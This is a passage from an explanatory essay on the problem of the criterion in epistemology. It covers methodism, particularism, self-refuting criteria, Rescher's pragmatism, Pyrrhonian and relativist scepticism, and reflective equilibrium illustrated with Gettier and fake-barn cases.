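Chisholm objects to every form of methodism on the grounds that its starting criterion covers a great deal and that the choice of criterion is "completely arbitrary". Locke never explained how he arrived at his. Chisholm finds this especially odd in an empiricist, who claims to proceed cautiously from experience and yet begins with a generalisation about all knowledge. Adopting the wrong criterion may also lead us to misclassify all our beliefs, whereas wrongly counting one belief as knowledge is a single error.

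Methodists can reply that particularism is arbitrary too, since particularists offer no argument for their starting cases. Chisholm's particularism does assume less at each step. It is safer to assume that this is a hand than that all knowledge of the world derives from the senses, and we can give up one case while keeping the others. But this advantage is only a matter of degree, because a particularist needs quite a long list of cases to derive any criteria.

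Chisholm's other objection applies only to empiricism. He says that when we apply Hume's criterion we throw out the good apples with the bad and are left with "a few parings or skins". By that criterion, we can't know that there are trees, houses, atoms or other people, or even a self that has the sensations. Chisholm thinks a consistent Hume would also have given up knowledge of past sensations, leaving only the knowledge that certain sensations exist now.

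This assumes that the beliefs about trees and houses were good apples, which is what Hume denied. Sosa says that people who reject Hume's and Descartes's criteria for this reason are reasoning as particularists. The objection begs the question against Hume, but it works better against Locke. Locke thought we do know about the things around us, so if his criterion really leads to Hume's conclusion, he has to give up either the criterion or that claim.

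A methodist can avoid this objection and still be open to the charge of arbitrariness. Suppose someone starts with St Augustine's principle of trusting the senses, which Chisholm derived from cases. This criterion rules out much less than Hume's, so we can claim to know about trees and houses, but we still have no reason to start with it.

### Applying a criterion to itself

If a criterion covers every belief, it also covers the belief that the criterion is correct, so we can ask whether that belief passes.

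The advice to believe only what is certain is neither true nor false, but it rests on the claim that only what is certain is worth believing. On Chisholm's scale, nothing is better to believe than a certainty, but it is better to believe that 8 and 5 make 13 than to believe any general theory of what is worth believing. The claim is therefore not certain, and by its own standard it is not worth believing. This doesn't prove the claim false, but nobody can consistently accept it. Someone could still follow the advice as a policy, as people resolve never to lend money, but the reasons for adopting the policy would also be less than certain.

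The best-known failure of this kind is the verifiability criterion, which the logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, used to clear away metaphysics. They held that a statement has meaning only if it is true or false by definition, or if some possible set of observations would settle whether it is true. This is a criterion of meaning rather than truth, but it does much the same work as Hume's test for books. We can put the criterion through both of its own tests:

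- It doesn't seem to be true by definition. Believers and atheists understand "God made the world" well enough to disagree about it, and somebody who says that the sentence has meaning is not contradicting himself.
- Observation doesn't support it either. We could observe which statements people treat as meaningful, but they treat a good deal of metaphysics that way, so the observations would count against it.

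The criterion is thus either meaningless by its own standard or a false report of how people use the word. The positivists' best defence was to offer it as a proposal. A. J. Ayer, who had brought the doctrine to English readers, wrote in 1946 that he regarded it as a definition, though not an entirely arbitrary one. But anyone can decline a proposal, and the obvious reason to accept this one would be that it keeps science and excludes metaphysics.

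The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* notes that scientific laws don't meet the positivists' criterion of meaning. "All copper expands when heated" covers an unlimited number of cases, and no set of observations covers them all. Ayer had tried a looser version, under which a statement has meaning if, combined with other premises, it implies something observable that those premises don't imply alone. He later admitted that any statement would pass. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together imply that this is white, which we can check by looking, and the second premise doesn't imply it alone. The positivists were now judging their criterion by whether it sorted particular statements correctly, much as Chisholm judged his principles about perception.

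A criterion that fails its own test refutes itself only if meeting it is required for anything to be acceptable. Descartes's rule that clear and distinct perceptions are true leaves open whether other beliefs are true as well, so it would not refute itself even if nobody perceived it clearly and distinctly. The problem is how Descartes defended it. He feared that a powerful deceiver might mislead him even about what seemed clearest, and he answered this fear by proving that God exists and does not deceive. But he had to trust his clear and distinct perceptions to follow the proof. Antoine Arnauld pointed this out at the time, and the difficulty became known as the Cartesian circle, which Floridi links to the ancient diallelus.

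Descartes's proof is an example of epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source or method to show that the same source or method is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains why it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with this. If a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, we can use it to argue for its own reliability, and knowledge seems too easy to get. If we must first know that the source is reliable, the problem of the criterion returns. So a criterion gains very little by passing its own test. The rule "Believe whatever is written in this book", for example, passes as long as it is written in the book.

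### Criteria that need no proof

Methodists can also reply that we may know a criterion directly, without an argument. Particularists can't easily object to this if they claim to know immediately that they have a hand. Chisholm can't easily deny it either, because he thinks we know some general truths this way. He calls a proposition axiomatic for a person if it is necessarily true and if, necessarily, it is evident to that person whenever he believes it. If a methodist's criterion were axiomatic, it would be broad without being arbitrary.

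Principles that are both self-evident and useful are hard to find. One candidate is that if two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false. Anyone who understands this can see that it is true. But it doesn't tell us which belief to drop, and a fanatic whose beliefs are consistent can accept it without changing any of them.

The rules of arithmetic are easier to justify. We can prove from what the digits stand for that carrying the tens works, without already knowing the sum of any long column. So checking a method's results against known cases is not the only way to show that the method is good, which counts against the sceptic's second premise. The proof does rely on other knowledge about numbers, though. That is acceptable in defending a method for one subject, but someone defending a criterion for all knowledge has no other knowledge to rely on. And no criterion strong enough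 to sort our beliefs about the world seems to be self-evident. Many philosophers have understood Locke's, for example, and rejected it.

### Rescher's test by results

A criterion that is not self-evident might still be justified by how well it works in practice. In *Epistemology* (2003), the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher treats the problem of the criterion as one of quality control. Since we can't compare a standard's results directly with the truth, he tests the standard by what happens when we act on those results.

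His position is called methodological pragmatism because he judges methods, rather than single beliefs, by how well they work in practice. A false belief can pay off by luck, but a method that people apply thousands of times to different problems is much less likely to succeed that way. Suppose that a harbour master wants a method for predicting high water. Rescher's procedure would go roughly as follows:

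1. Start with information that has some initial credibility, because it is plausible in itself or comes from a reliable source. The harbour master takes old tide records and sailors' reports as correct until something counts against them.
2. Use the method to organise this information into a system, preferring accounts that are simple and uniform. For example, she relates the tides to the phases of the moon.
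3. Act on the result. Ships enter when she predicts deep water, and they either float or run aground.
4. Keep the methods that succeed and revise the ones that fail. If somebody proposes predicting tides from dreams, that method goes through the same trial.
5. Connect success with truth, by showing that the method, its results and our explanation of why it works all fit together.

Rescher describes this as two interlocking cycles, one of theoretical coherence and one of practical effectiveness, and he thinks we have justified a method only when the two cycles fit together. He makes control over nature, of which prediction is the minimal form, the final test of our theories, because nature is indifferent to our purposes and beliefs.

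Rescher's version of methodism is much less dogmatic than Descartes's. We begin by assuming that simple and uniform accounts are better, and our experience in using them then supports or undermines the assumption. Rescher thinks the preference has survived long testing in the history of science, but that it would have misled us in a sufficiently different world. He doesn't claim that the results are certain. He compares scientific knowledge to a circle on a blackboard, which we call a circle although nobody can draw a perfect one.

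Amico nevertheless argued that Rescher is a methodist who assumes his criterion, coherence, from the start. In the last step of his procedure, Rescher relies on coherence to get from success to truth. He needs it because a method that works, in that the ships float, may still produce false beliefs. Astronomers, for example, predicted eclipses for centuries with the earth at the centre of their models. If we ask why coherence is a sign of truth, Rescher can say that methods which aim at it have been successful. But then he is assuming the link between success and truth that coherence was supposed to provide.

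Rescher replies to part of this. By coherence he means coherence with credible data, so a consistent fairy tale doesn't qualify, and he holds that practical success justifies the preference for simple and uniform systems. He also argues that truth is equivalent to ideal coherence, the best possible fit with perfect data. But nobody has perfect data, so this equivalence can't show that the systems we have are close to the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the problem of the criterion suggests that he might accept Amico's charge, because he thought the problem was something to "meet and overcome" rather than solve.

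Rescher defends circular justification more directly in his argument for being rational, which Harvey Siegel examines in *Rescher on the Justification of Rationality* (1992). Rescher argues that it is rational to follow the usual standards of rational inquiry because we want rationally cogent answers to our questions and following those standards is the best available way to get them. A sceptic will object that this tells people to be rational because it is rational. Rescher replies that anyone who asks for a justification is asking for reasons, so the circle is unavoidable and harmless.

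Siegel accepts the reply but thinks it undercuts Rescher's pragmatism. He thinks it succeeds because people who seriously ask why they should be rational have already agreed to let reasons decide, not because of practical success. If Siegel is right, no serious questioner can reject the criterion of going by the best reasons. But Descartes, Hume and Reid could all have accepted this criterion without settling which of them had the best reasons.

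The test by results also depends on someone judging, in a particular case, that a ship has run aground, so Rescher has not entirely removed the sceptic's second premise. But people with different methods can share this judgment. The harbour master and the man who trusts his dreams can both see the ship stuck in the mud without a theory of tides. Checking a method this way is quite close to biting an apple. It works less well for beliefs that yield no predictions, such as a belief about a past event that left no traces.

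### What a criterion is for

Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes for people working on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), argues that criteria rest on purposes. His reason is that we cannot say a criterion succeeds until we know what we want it to do. He and Yoav Ravid edited the entry on the problem at the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. The entry's version of the circle includes the self-application test, since a criterion that you know to be true must satisfy itself. It concludes that knowledge has to rest on something other than more knowledge, and lists self-consistency, ungrounded assumptions and purpose as the common candidates.

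Worley regards methodism as a special case of particularism in which the thing we take on trust is a criterion. He favours appealing to purpose, though he thinks this is only part of the answer. In his view, we can't say one way of knowing is better than another until we have chosen what we want the knowledge for.

The idea that a purpose can settle the method is attractive when the task is sorting apples. A cider maker wants the bitter apples that someone choosing apples to eat would throw out, and neither is sorting badly. With beliefs, a purpose can plausibly settle how strict to be. Someone picking mushrooms for dinner should reject any that might be poisonous, but a naturalist counting species would miss too many by doing the same. For the same reason, people who validate a test of AI systems have to say what use they are validating it for.

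Worley doesn't make the much stronger claim that purposes settle which beliefs are true. He denies that his view lets us believe whatever we want, and says that most people, most of the time, should aim at beliefs that best predict what they will observe. Whether a mushroom is poisonous, for example, doesn't depend on what the picker wants it for. To find out whether a criterion has helped us predict our observations, we have to make some observations and trust them, as the harbour master does when she looks at the ship.

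## Scepticism: neither question can be answered first

Particularists complain that a criterion chosen without known cases is arbitrary, and methodists complain that a list of cases chosen without a criterion is arbitrary too. Criterion sceptics think both complaints are right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the criterion states their position as two claims about the questions of which propositions are true and how we can tell:

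(i) Neither question has an answer that is independent of an answer to the other.

(ii) If neither question has an independent answer, neither has an answer at all.

Claim (i) combines two premises: that we need a criterion to judge cases, and that we need judged cases to support a criterion. Claim (ii) rests on the premise that circular support is not allowed. Particularists and methodists deny (i), while people who revise cases and criteria together deny (ii).

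### The demon and the criterion

The more familiar kind of sceptic doubts that we know anything about the world outside our minds. Talvinen gives the usual argument. To know that I have two hands, I must be able to rule out that an all-powerful demon is deceiving me. I can't rule that out, so I don't know that I have two hands.

The demon argument starts from a claim about what knowledge requires, so anyone who sincerely offers it is a methodist with a very strict criterion. A criterion sceptic doesn't grant that we know what knowledge requires, so she can't offer the argument as her own.

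The two doubts also differ in scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* describes many traditional problems, such as whether we can know other minds, as restricted forms of scepticism that deny us knowledge in one domain. Someone who doubts the external world can still claim to know arithmetic and their own sensations, but the criterion sceptic asks how we tell true from false in those areas too.

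In another way, criterion scepticism may claim less, since on Mark Nelson's reading it leaves our ordinary knowledge intact. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, similarly holds that this sceptic denies only that we can properly claim either to know things or not to know them. Pickavance still thinks this would make every kind of inquiry hopeless.

The circle can also arise within a single subject. Bryson Brown argued in 2006 that scepticism about the past is a limited version of the problem of the criterion. Bertrand Russell imagined that the world came into being five minutes ago, with our apparent memories of earlier times. To dismiss this possibility we need a criterion for trusting memory, but we can learn how reliable memory has been only by remembering. Ruth Weintraub argued in 1995 that Hume's attack on induction, or inferring the future from the past,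 was a special case of the same problem.

### Chisholm's charge against the sceptic

Chisholm admitted that he begged the question against the sceptic, but thought the sceptic did the same to him. An argument begs the question against an opponent if it assumes something the opponent denies. Suppose a sceptic asserts (i) and (ii) and concludes that we know neither cases nor criteria. Particularists and methodists reject (i) and revisers reject (ii), so each opponent denies one of her premises, and Chisholm's charge is correct. Michael DePaul also concluded in 2009 that every response to the problem, including the sceptical one, begs the question.

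The sceptic may protest that she hasn't simply assumed her position. She found both particularism and methodism arbitrary, which left scepticism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article replies that anyone can argue like this. A particularist could point out the faults of methodism and scepticism and adopt particularism as the one left. If none of the three positions has anything in itself to recommend it, the faults of two are no reason to adopt the third.

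This reply works against someone who holds that the two questions have no answers, but it is less effective against someone who just stops judging. If the three positions were equally well supported, the natural response would be to withhold judgment about all of them, as we do about a distant animal that might or might not be a dog. An ancient sceptic would therefore have welcomed Chisholm's claim that scepticism has no more to recommend it than its rivals.

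Chisholm breaks the tie by adding that we do know many things. Talvinen objects that we could settle the problem of free will just as easily, by announcing that we do choose our actions. But a follower of Moore would say there never was a tie, because it is more certain that this is a hand than that either of the sceptic's claims is true.

A more cautious sceptic could assert nothing herself and argue only from what her opponents grant. Particularists grant that a criterion needs cases, and use this against Locke. Methodists grant that cases need a criterion, and use this against people who were sure that Mr Smith was honest. The sceptic derives the circle from these two concessions, and she doesn't beg the question because both premises come from her opponents.

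But the sceptic hasn't refuted any opponent either, because no single opponent made both concessions. A particularist can follow the derivation and still deny that cases need a criterion. The argument persuades only someone who accepts all its premises, so its force depends on how many of us accept them before taking a side.

### A conflict without a sceptic

Andrew Cling thinks that most of us accept premises of this kind. He defended joint revision in 1994, but by 2009 he had moved to a sceptical position. He first worked out the conflict for reasons in general. In *The epistemic regress problem*, he lists three assumptions:

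1. Reasons require support.
2. No proposition has support if all it has behind it is an endless regress of reasons.
3. Some proposition has support.

Each assumption is plausible, but they can't all be true. If a proposition has support, then by the first assumption the reason for it needs support, and so does the reason for that reason. The sequence never ends, whether it keeps reaching new reasons or returns to old ones. By the second assumption, the proposition therefore has no support.

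The conflict over criteria has the same structure. We think that some of our beliefs pass a good test of truth. We also think that a test can support a belief only if something supports the test, and that an endless or circular chain of support supports nothing. Cling treats both conflicts as instances of what he calls the paradox of reasons.

No sceptic appears in either list. Cling argues that the commitments of people who reject scepticism conflict with one another whether or not a sceptic points this out. Chisholm's charge therefore doesn't apply, since a person who discovers that her own beliefs conflict isn't arguing against an opponent.

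The conflict shows that at least one of the three statements is false, but not which one, so it doesn't show that the sceptic is right. The sceptic gives up the claim that some beliefs pass a good test. Moore would keep that claim and reject one of the others, even if he couldn't yet say what was wrong with it.

To get from the conflict to scepticism, Cling needs to block the other ways out, and he considers four ways of explaining how a belief could have support:

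- It rests on raw sensation, before we have put any concepts to it.
- It rests on something that nobody in the present inquiry is questioning, as a surveyor relies on her tape measure.
- It rests on an endless series of reasons.
- It fits into a coherent whole.

Cling argues that each of these either needs a further reason or relies on a condition that is arbitrary from the believer's own point of view. For example, Lemos and Sankey think we can know that this is a hand because the belief meets a correct criterion, whether or not we know that it does. Cling would object that, as far as we can tell from the inside, we are in the same position as a fanatic who thinks his visions meet a correct criterion.

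They would probably answer that knowledge doesn't depend on what we can tell from the inside. That answer brings back the clash of intuitions that Talvinen thought neither side could do much to settle. If he is right, Cling's conflict has force only for people who think a knower must be able to tell knowledge from error from the inside. Many people do think so when they reflect on it, which may be why the problem keeps returning.

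### Suspending judgment as a way of life

The Pyrrhonists didn't assert (i) and (ii). According to Talvinen, Sextus Empiricus distinguished three kinds of philosopher. Dogmatists think they have found the truth. Academic sceptics, who came out of Plato's school, think nobody can find it. Pyrrhonists are still looking for it. The Greek word for "sceptic" is related to the word for "inquirer".

Sextus describes scepticism as an ability to set equally strong arguments against each other. He calls this balance equipollence, and the suspension of judgment that follows "a standstill of the intellect". He says the first sceptics hoped to gain peace of mind by finding out which appearances were true. They couldn't decide, so they suspended judgment, and peace of mind followed anyway.

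Talvinen thinks it is false that every claim has an equally convincing opposite, and it is hard to see what could weigh equally against two plus two being four. When Sextus can't think of a counterargument, he replies that one may exist that nobody has found yet, so we still shouldn't assent. But this reply can be made to every argument, good or bad, and a person who always uses it can never finish an inquiry. It is also hard to reconcile with Sextus's remarks elsewhere that he suspends judgment only up to now, which suggest that a good enough argument could change his mind.

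If equipollence is only a report of what happens in a Pyrrhonist's mind, it gives the rest of us no reason to suspend judgment. Talvinen prefers to read it as the principle that we should suspend judgment when the reasons on each side are equal. That makes Pyrrhonism more interesting, but it gives the sceptic a general rule about belief that looks very much like a criterion. Sextus's best answer is probably that he borrows the rule from his opponents and shows them what follows from it.

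One objection is that nobody can live this way, because someone who believed nothing would have no reason to eat or to get out of the way of a cart. Sextus answers that sceptics have a criterion for action, which is how things appear. Honey appears sweet to him, and he suspends judgment only about whether it really is sweet. The appearance is enough for him to act on, so he can still choose to put honey on his bread.

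The reply works well for habits and appetites but less well for harder choices. Suppose a Pyrrhonist has a sick child and two treatments to choose between. He compares what happened to other patients, one treatment appears better, and he uses it. He can say that he is only following an appearance, but he has weighed the evidence and staked his child's health on the result. It is hard to see how his state of mind differs from that of an ordinary parent who believes, without being certain, that the treatment is better. Making Pyrrhonism easier to live by therefore seems to leave the Pyrrhonist with less to suspend.

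Inquiry is harder still for a Pyrrhonist, who can collect and compare appearances, as the harbour master did with her tide records, but can never claim to have found anything out. Sextus could reply that this is what it means to be still looking. That reply is consistent, but most people who inquire want to be able to recognise the answer if they find it.

### Amico's squared circle

If nobody can answer the sceptic, there may be no reason to try. Robert Amico defended this thought with a theory of what problems are. He held that a question poses a philosophical problem for a person if only theory can answer it and the person has rational doubt about the answer, meaning that they would be justified in withholding belief. We can remove the doubt by finding a true answer, which solves the problem, or by seeing that an adequate answer is impossible, which dissolves it.

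Amico's example of a dissolved problem is the squared circle. Someone might puzzle over how to make a circle that is also a square, but once he sees that there can't be such a thing, he has nothing left to doubt and doesn't feel that he has failed. Amico thinks the problem of the criterion dissolves in the same way. At first we wonder how to answer Chisholm's questions in a way we could justify to the sceptic. Then we notice that every answer begs the question, recognise that no answer could satisfy the sceptic, and stop worrying.

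Sharon Ryan objected in 1996 that Amico's view concedes the sceptic's point, since it is sceptics who say that the questions have no acceptable answer. Amico replied that scepticism isn't a solution either, because sceptics can't justify their position to particularists or methodists. He thinks that the problem disappears without a winner, since no party can justify itself to the others.

This reply shows that the sceptic can't win the debate, but it doesn't meet Ryan's objection, which was about what is left for us to believe once the debate is over. Amico treats two doubts as one. The first is about whether we can justify our beliefs to the sceptic, and it ends when we see that we can't. The second is about whether we know anything, and it ends only if knowing something doesn't require being able to justify it to a sceptic. Particularists already hold that it doesn't, so any comfort they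 take from Amico's proposal isn't new.

Talvinen adds that the comparison with squaring the circle fails because nobody starts out convinced that he can do it, whereas we are all convinced that we know things. We lose nothing when we learn that the circle can't be squared. He also thinks the argument proves too much, since it would let us dismiss free will or the existence of moral values as soon as we gave up on finding an answer. Cling finds the conflict in our own commitments, so on this view, showing that the questions have no answer only states the problem.

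### From no criterion to every criterion

Relativists draw a more optimistic conclusion from the sceptic's argument. Sankey states the argument in terms of norms, his word for the standards and rules that justify beliefs. A norm can justify beliefs only if it is itself justified. Every attempt to justify a norm ends in the regress, circle or bare assumption that Sextus described, so no norm is justified.

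A Pyrrhonist suspends judgment at this point. The relativist reasons instead that if no norm has a justification, none is better justified than another, and all are equally rational to adopt. On this view, beliefs can be justified only by the norms of the believer's own culture or period. A belief based on a poison oracle is then as well justified among people who consult oracles as a belief based on an experiment is among scientists. Sankey finds versions of the sceptical argument in discussions of relativism by Thomas Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend, Karl Popper and other philosophers and historians of science, though he doesn't claim that all of them were relativists.

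Markus Seidel objected that someone who accepts the sceptical argument has no right to call local justification genuine. Sankey answered by distinguishing weak from strong justification. A belief is weakly justified if some norm supports it, and strongly justified if that norm is also justified. Relativists allow weak justification but deny that anyone has the strong kind.

This makes relativism consistent, but it also weakens the argument. The argument's first premise is that a norm can justify beliefs only if it is itself justified. If that is true, local norms justify nothing, and the relativist should be a sceptic. If it is true only of strong justification, then showing that every norm lacks a proof doesn't show that every norm is equally good. Two clocks may have gone unchecked for years, leaving their owners with no proof that either is right, but one may still keep much better time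 than the other.

Sankey argues that the relativist's mistake is to borrow from the sceptic. Since the claim that all norms are equal rests on the sceptical argument, any good reply to the sceptic also undermines relativism. Sankey's own reply is to judge norms by particular things we know. But someone who accepts the sceptical argument can't use that reply, and if he is consistent he will suspend judgment about both the oracle and the experiment.

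## Revising cases and criteria together

When a case and a criterion conflict, particularists change the criterion and methodists change their minds about the case. We could also decide each conflict as it comes up, sometimes revising the criterion and sometimes our judgment of the case. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed this in the 1950s as the way to justify rules of inference. We change a rule if it allows an inference that we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule that we can't bring ourselves to change. Goodman admitted that this was circular, but thought the circle was virtuous.

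John Rawls named the result "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he applied the procedure to moral principles. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, define it as a state in which a person's beliefs about cases, principles and background theories fit together and the person knows that they do. Most of the literature is about ethics, but the procedure works the same way for knowledge.

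### One round of adjustment

Suppose we want a criterion of knowledge and begin with verdicts that few people would dispute. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain knows that it is raining. A gambler who picks the winning horse at random doesn't know that it will win. A medieval astronomer didn't know that the sun goes round the earth, however good his reasons were. We also begin with the rule that knowledge is justified true belief. The rule fits the verdicts, since the gambler has no justification and the astronomer's belief was false.

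In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to the rule that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, so according to the rule he has knowledge. Most philosophers who read the paper agreed that he doesn't have knowledge.

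Smith is right by luck, as the gambler was, and it would be odd to treat them differently. So instead of keeping the rule and insisting that Smith knows, we keep the verdict that he doesn't know and amend the rule to say that knowledge is justified true belief that the person did not infer from anything false. Smith relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job, so he no longer counts as knowing, and our other verdicts stay the same.

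Ted Warfield described a case in 2005 that the amended rule gets wrong. A speaker with 100 handouts counts 53 people in the room and concludes that she has enough. She has counted one person twice, and there are only 52. Because she inferred her conclusion from a false belief, the amended rule implies that she doesn't know it, but she plainly does. If we kept the rule, we would have to deny knowledge to almost anyone whose reasoning includes a slightly wrong figure. So we change the rule again, to require only that the person's reasons don't depend on the falsehood. The speaker would still have had good reasons if she had concluded only that there were about fifty people, whereas Smith would have had no reason for his conclusion without his false belief about Jones.

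Alvin Goldman published a harder case in 1976. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is one. He is right, but the district is full of painted barn fronts that look real from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn. Henry hasn't relied on anything false, so the rule implies that he knows it is a barn. Many philosophers say he doesn't, because almost any of the fronts would have fooled him.

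We could amend the rule again to say that nobody knows something if they could easily have been mistaken about it. But our verdict on Henry is less firm than our verdict on Smith. If we move the fakes to the next county, where Henry might have driven instead, it is hard to say whether he knows. His luck in looking at a real barn can also explain why we were tempted to deny that he knows, but someone who glances up just in time to see a meteor is lucky too, and she knows what she saw. So it is reasonable to keep the rule as it is and give up the verdict. People who mark essays or AI models' answers often adjust their standards and marks to each other in a similar way.

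Chisholm also gave up a case, but he did so because he learned that Mr Smith was a thief, not because the case conflicted with a principle. Lemos thinks that a commonsense philosopher can use reflective equilibrium. Greco objects that such philosophers give priority to their judgments about cases, which reflective equilibrium does not. Sankey tries to reconcile commonsense philosophy with reflective equilibrium by noting that Moore's belief that he has hands fits his other beliefs, such as that his eyesight is reliable. He concludes that this isn't enough, because someone who thinks that we know the cases first has no reason to give one up for the sake of a principle. This matters less for Henry's case, since a particularist can say he was never sure about it, than for Moore's hands case, which a particularist won't give up but a reviser might.

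### What the revisers start from

Kauppinen and Hirvelä count 256 ways of specifying the method. For the problem of the criterion, the most important choice is what we start from, because it largely settles which of the sceptic's premises we have to reject. Those premises are that judgments about cases need support from a criterion, that a criterion needs support from cases, and that support can't run in a circle.

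Paul Moser (1989) starts from considered judgments about particular propositions, all of them open to revision. He uses them to work out criteria, then adjusts both until he has the best overall explanation. Like Chisholm, he denies that judging cases requires a criterion. He claims that he doesn't beg the question against a sceptic, because the revisions could lead us to conclude that we know very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the criterion replies that this defence works only against sceptics about particular subjects, such as the external world. Moser still says which propositions are true before he has a criterion, and the criterion sceptic denies that anyone can do that.

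Coherentists start from both beliefs about cases and beliefs about criteria. Andrew Cling (1994), in *Posing the problem of the criterion*, and Ted Poston (2011) accepted that neither kind of belief can be justified without the other, and rejected only the claim that circular support is worthless. Poston judges how well the beliefs fit together by how well they explain one another. He holds that no judgment or method is fixed, so even his standards of good explanation, such as simplicity, could change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article objects that Cling and Poston beg the question against particularists and methodists by assuming that neither kind of belief can be justified on its own.

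DePaul (1988), in *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics*, also starts from both sorts of belief, but takes no position on whether either could stand alone. According to the encyclopedia article, he still begs the question against the sceptic, because starting with beliefs about which propositions are true and how to tell assumes that we can answer both questions. DePaul had said in a note that he did not claim to escape this. The objection seems a little harsh, because a sceptic can agree that people have beliefs and deny only that the beliefs have any standing. DePaul could therefore start from these beliefs without claiming that they have any standing, but he would then have to explain how fitting them together gives them some.

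Earl Conee's applied evidentialism (2004) starts from evidence instead of beliefs, and the evidence is how cases and criteria seem to us. For example, it seems that Smith doesn't know about the coins, and it may also seem that nobody can know a thing by luck. We then drop some of these intuitions, form new ones and give some more weight than others, until they fit together. Conee doesn't deny any of the sceptic's premises at the outset, and the process could end with no method seeming right and with us suspending judgment about everything. If it ends in knowledge instead, how things seemed must have supported some beliefs about cases before we had a criterion, and some criteria before we had known cases. Conee would then have to reject the premises that we need a criterion to know any cases and known cases to find a criterion.

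In a 2009 book, Ernest Sosa distinguishes two levels of knowledge. We have animal knowledge when a sufficiently reliable faculty, such as good eyesight, produces our belief, whether or not we have any view about the faculty. We have reflective knowledge when we also understand how the belief meets the correct criterion. Sosa starts from animal knowledge of particular things and uses it to work out the criterion. This gives us reflective knowledge of those things and strengthens our original animal knowledge. Like Moser, he denies that we must already know a criterion before we can rely on cases. A criterion sceptic will object that Sosa has simply assumed that we have animal knowledge.

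### Using a method without believing in it

Revising cases and criteria together is a procedure, but that does not make it methodism. Methodists also hold that we must have a correct criterion before we can judge any cases. DePaul points out that, in a broad sense, particularists have a procedure too. They collect their judgments about particular cases, generalise from them and apply the result to new cases. If having a procedure were enough to make someone a methodist, particularism and methodism would not differ.

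McCain and Rowley's *Pick Your Poison* (2013) defends Conee against the same charge by comparing methods to rules. Someone who never drives faster than 50 miles an hour acts in accordance with a rule against exceeding that speed, even if she has never heard of the rule. Similarly, a person can adjust how things seem to her until it all fits together without having any beliefs about reflective equilibrium, so she doesn't have to assume at the start that it is a good method. This defends the person who revises, but a philosopher who says that her beliefs are true because they fit together is using fit as a criterion and has to defend it.

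McCain and Rowley think Conee avoids begging the question, but has to allow that the method can give us good reasons before we have any reason to trust it. If, after long reflection, it seems to us that revising in this way is a good way to reach the truth, we will have used the method to justify itself. They conclude that we have to choose between begging the question and accepting a circle of this kind. They say that Moser also has to accept the circle, whereas McCain, in his encyclopedia article, treats Moser as begging the question.

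This circle differs from the one in the sceptic's argument because we use the method without taking the claim that it is good as a premise in support of itself. Conee, Sosa and James Van Cleve think such circles are harmless. If a method can justify beliefs about barns before we have vindicated it, it is hard to see why it couldn't justify beliefs about methods. Reflective equilibrium could also fail its own test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, one experiment found that the order in which professional philosophers heard cases affected their verdicts, and that reflection didn't reduce the effect. Such evidence could lead people who use the method to trust it less.

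Cling and Jonathan Vogel think that such circles are vicious. One reason is that bad methods can pass the same test. Suppose a roulette player has relied all night on the belief that runs of bad luck must end, and has lost. If we point out that his method keeps failing, he can reply that it is therefore about to succeed. Lynch and Silva (2016) also argue that letting such circular arguments justify their conclusions has worse consequences than William Alston, who defended the idea, had realised.

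But the example of the roulette player doesn't show that a good method can never support itself, so the defenders can keep their view if they have some other reason to think that revising seemings leads to truth. Whether it does depends mostly on how reliable the seemings are to begin with.

In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the reviewer of *Evidentialism*, Conee and Richard Feldman's defence of their theory of evidence, doubts that a proposition gains much credit just by striking us as true, because he worries that this would make it too easy to defeat the sceptic. He also objects that Conee and Feldman let evidence justify a belief even if we have no idea how the evidence supports it. We would be puzzled, he says, by a juror who argued that the defendant was guilty but had no idea how the evidence made this likely.

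The juror case gives us a good reason to demand an explanation in a trial, where people have to weigh evidence and persuade one another. It is a weaker reason to demand one everywhere, because a child who sees rain knows that it is raining even though she can't explain how her experience makes rain likely. The reviewer suggests that we might instead trust how things seem because it has usually turned out to be right. But we would have to rely on our memories to know this, so we would already be trusting how the past seems.

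### Different starting points

Two people can follow the procedure correctly and reach different results. We gave up the verdict that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Someone more attached to that verdict would have added a condition to the rule instead, and her beliefs would fit together as well as ours. Kauppinen and Hirvelä add that many versions of the method don't specify how people should adjust their beliefs. Under such a version, a person could reach equilibrium just by convincing himself that his rule and his verdict agree when they don't.

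The Stanford Encyclopedia's article reports T. M. Scanlon's reply to this. He says we should find where the two people's decisions first differed and ask which decision was better, even though it may not be ours. If both were equally good, both results may be justified, but it doesn't follow that every result is. Scanlon's reply seems right about Henry, since people who disagree about him may only be using the word "know" slightly differently.

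Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected in 2010 that a person could be in reflective equilibrium and still believe that he ought to kill people at random. Yuri Cath answered that the person would give up that belief if his other beliefs were sensible. To keep it, he would have to start with a whole set of bad beliefs, and then he might be very wrong without being unreasonable.

The same goes for the fanatic who says that an angel spoke to him. If he is otherwise like his neighbours, his belief conflicts with much that he accepts about dreams, and he will probably revise it. But a lifelong member of a sect, whose beliefs about visions all support one another, can revise carefully and still keep them all. DePaul allows for conversions, in which someone ends up rejecting most of what he started with, but a person can follow the method correctly without having one. So if visions are not a source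 of knowledge, a person can be in equilibrium without having knowledge.

### Whether fit is a sign of truth

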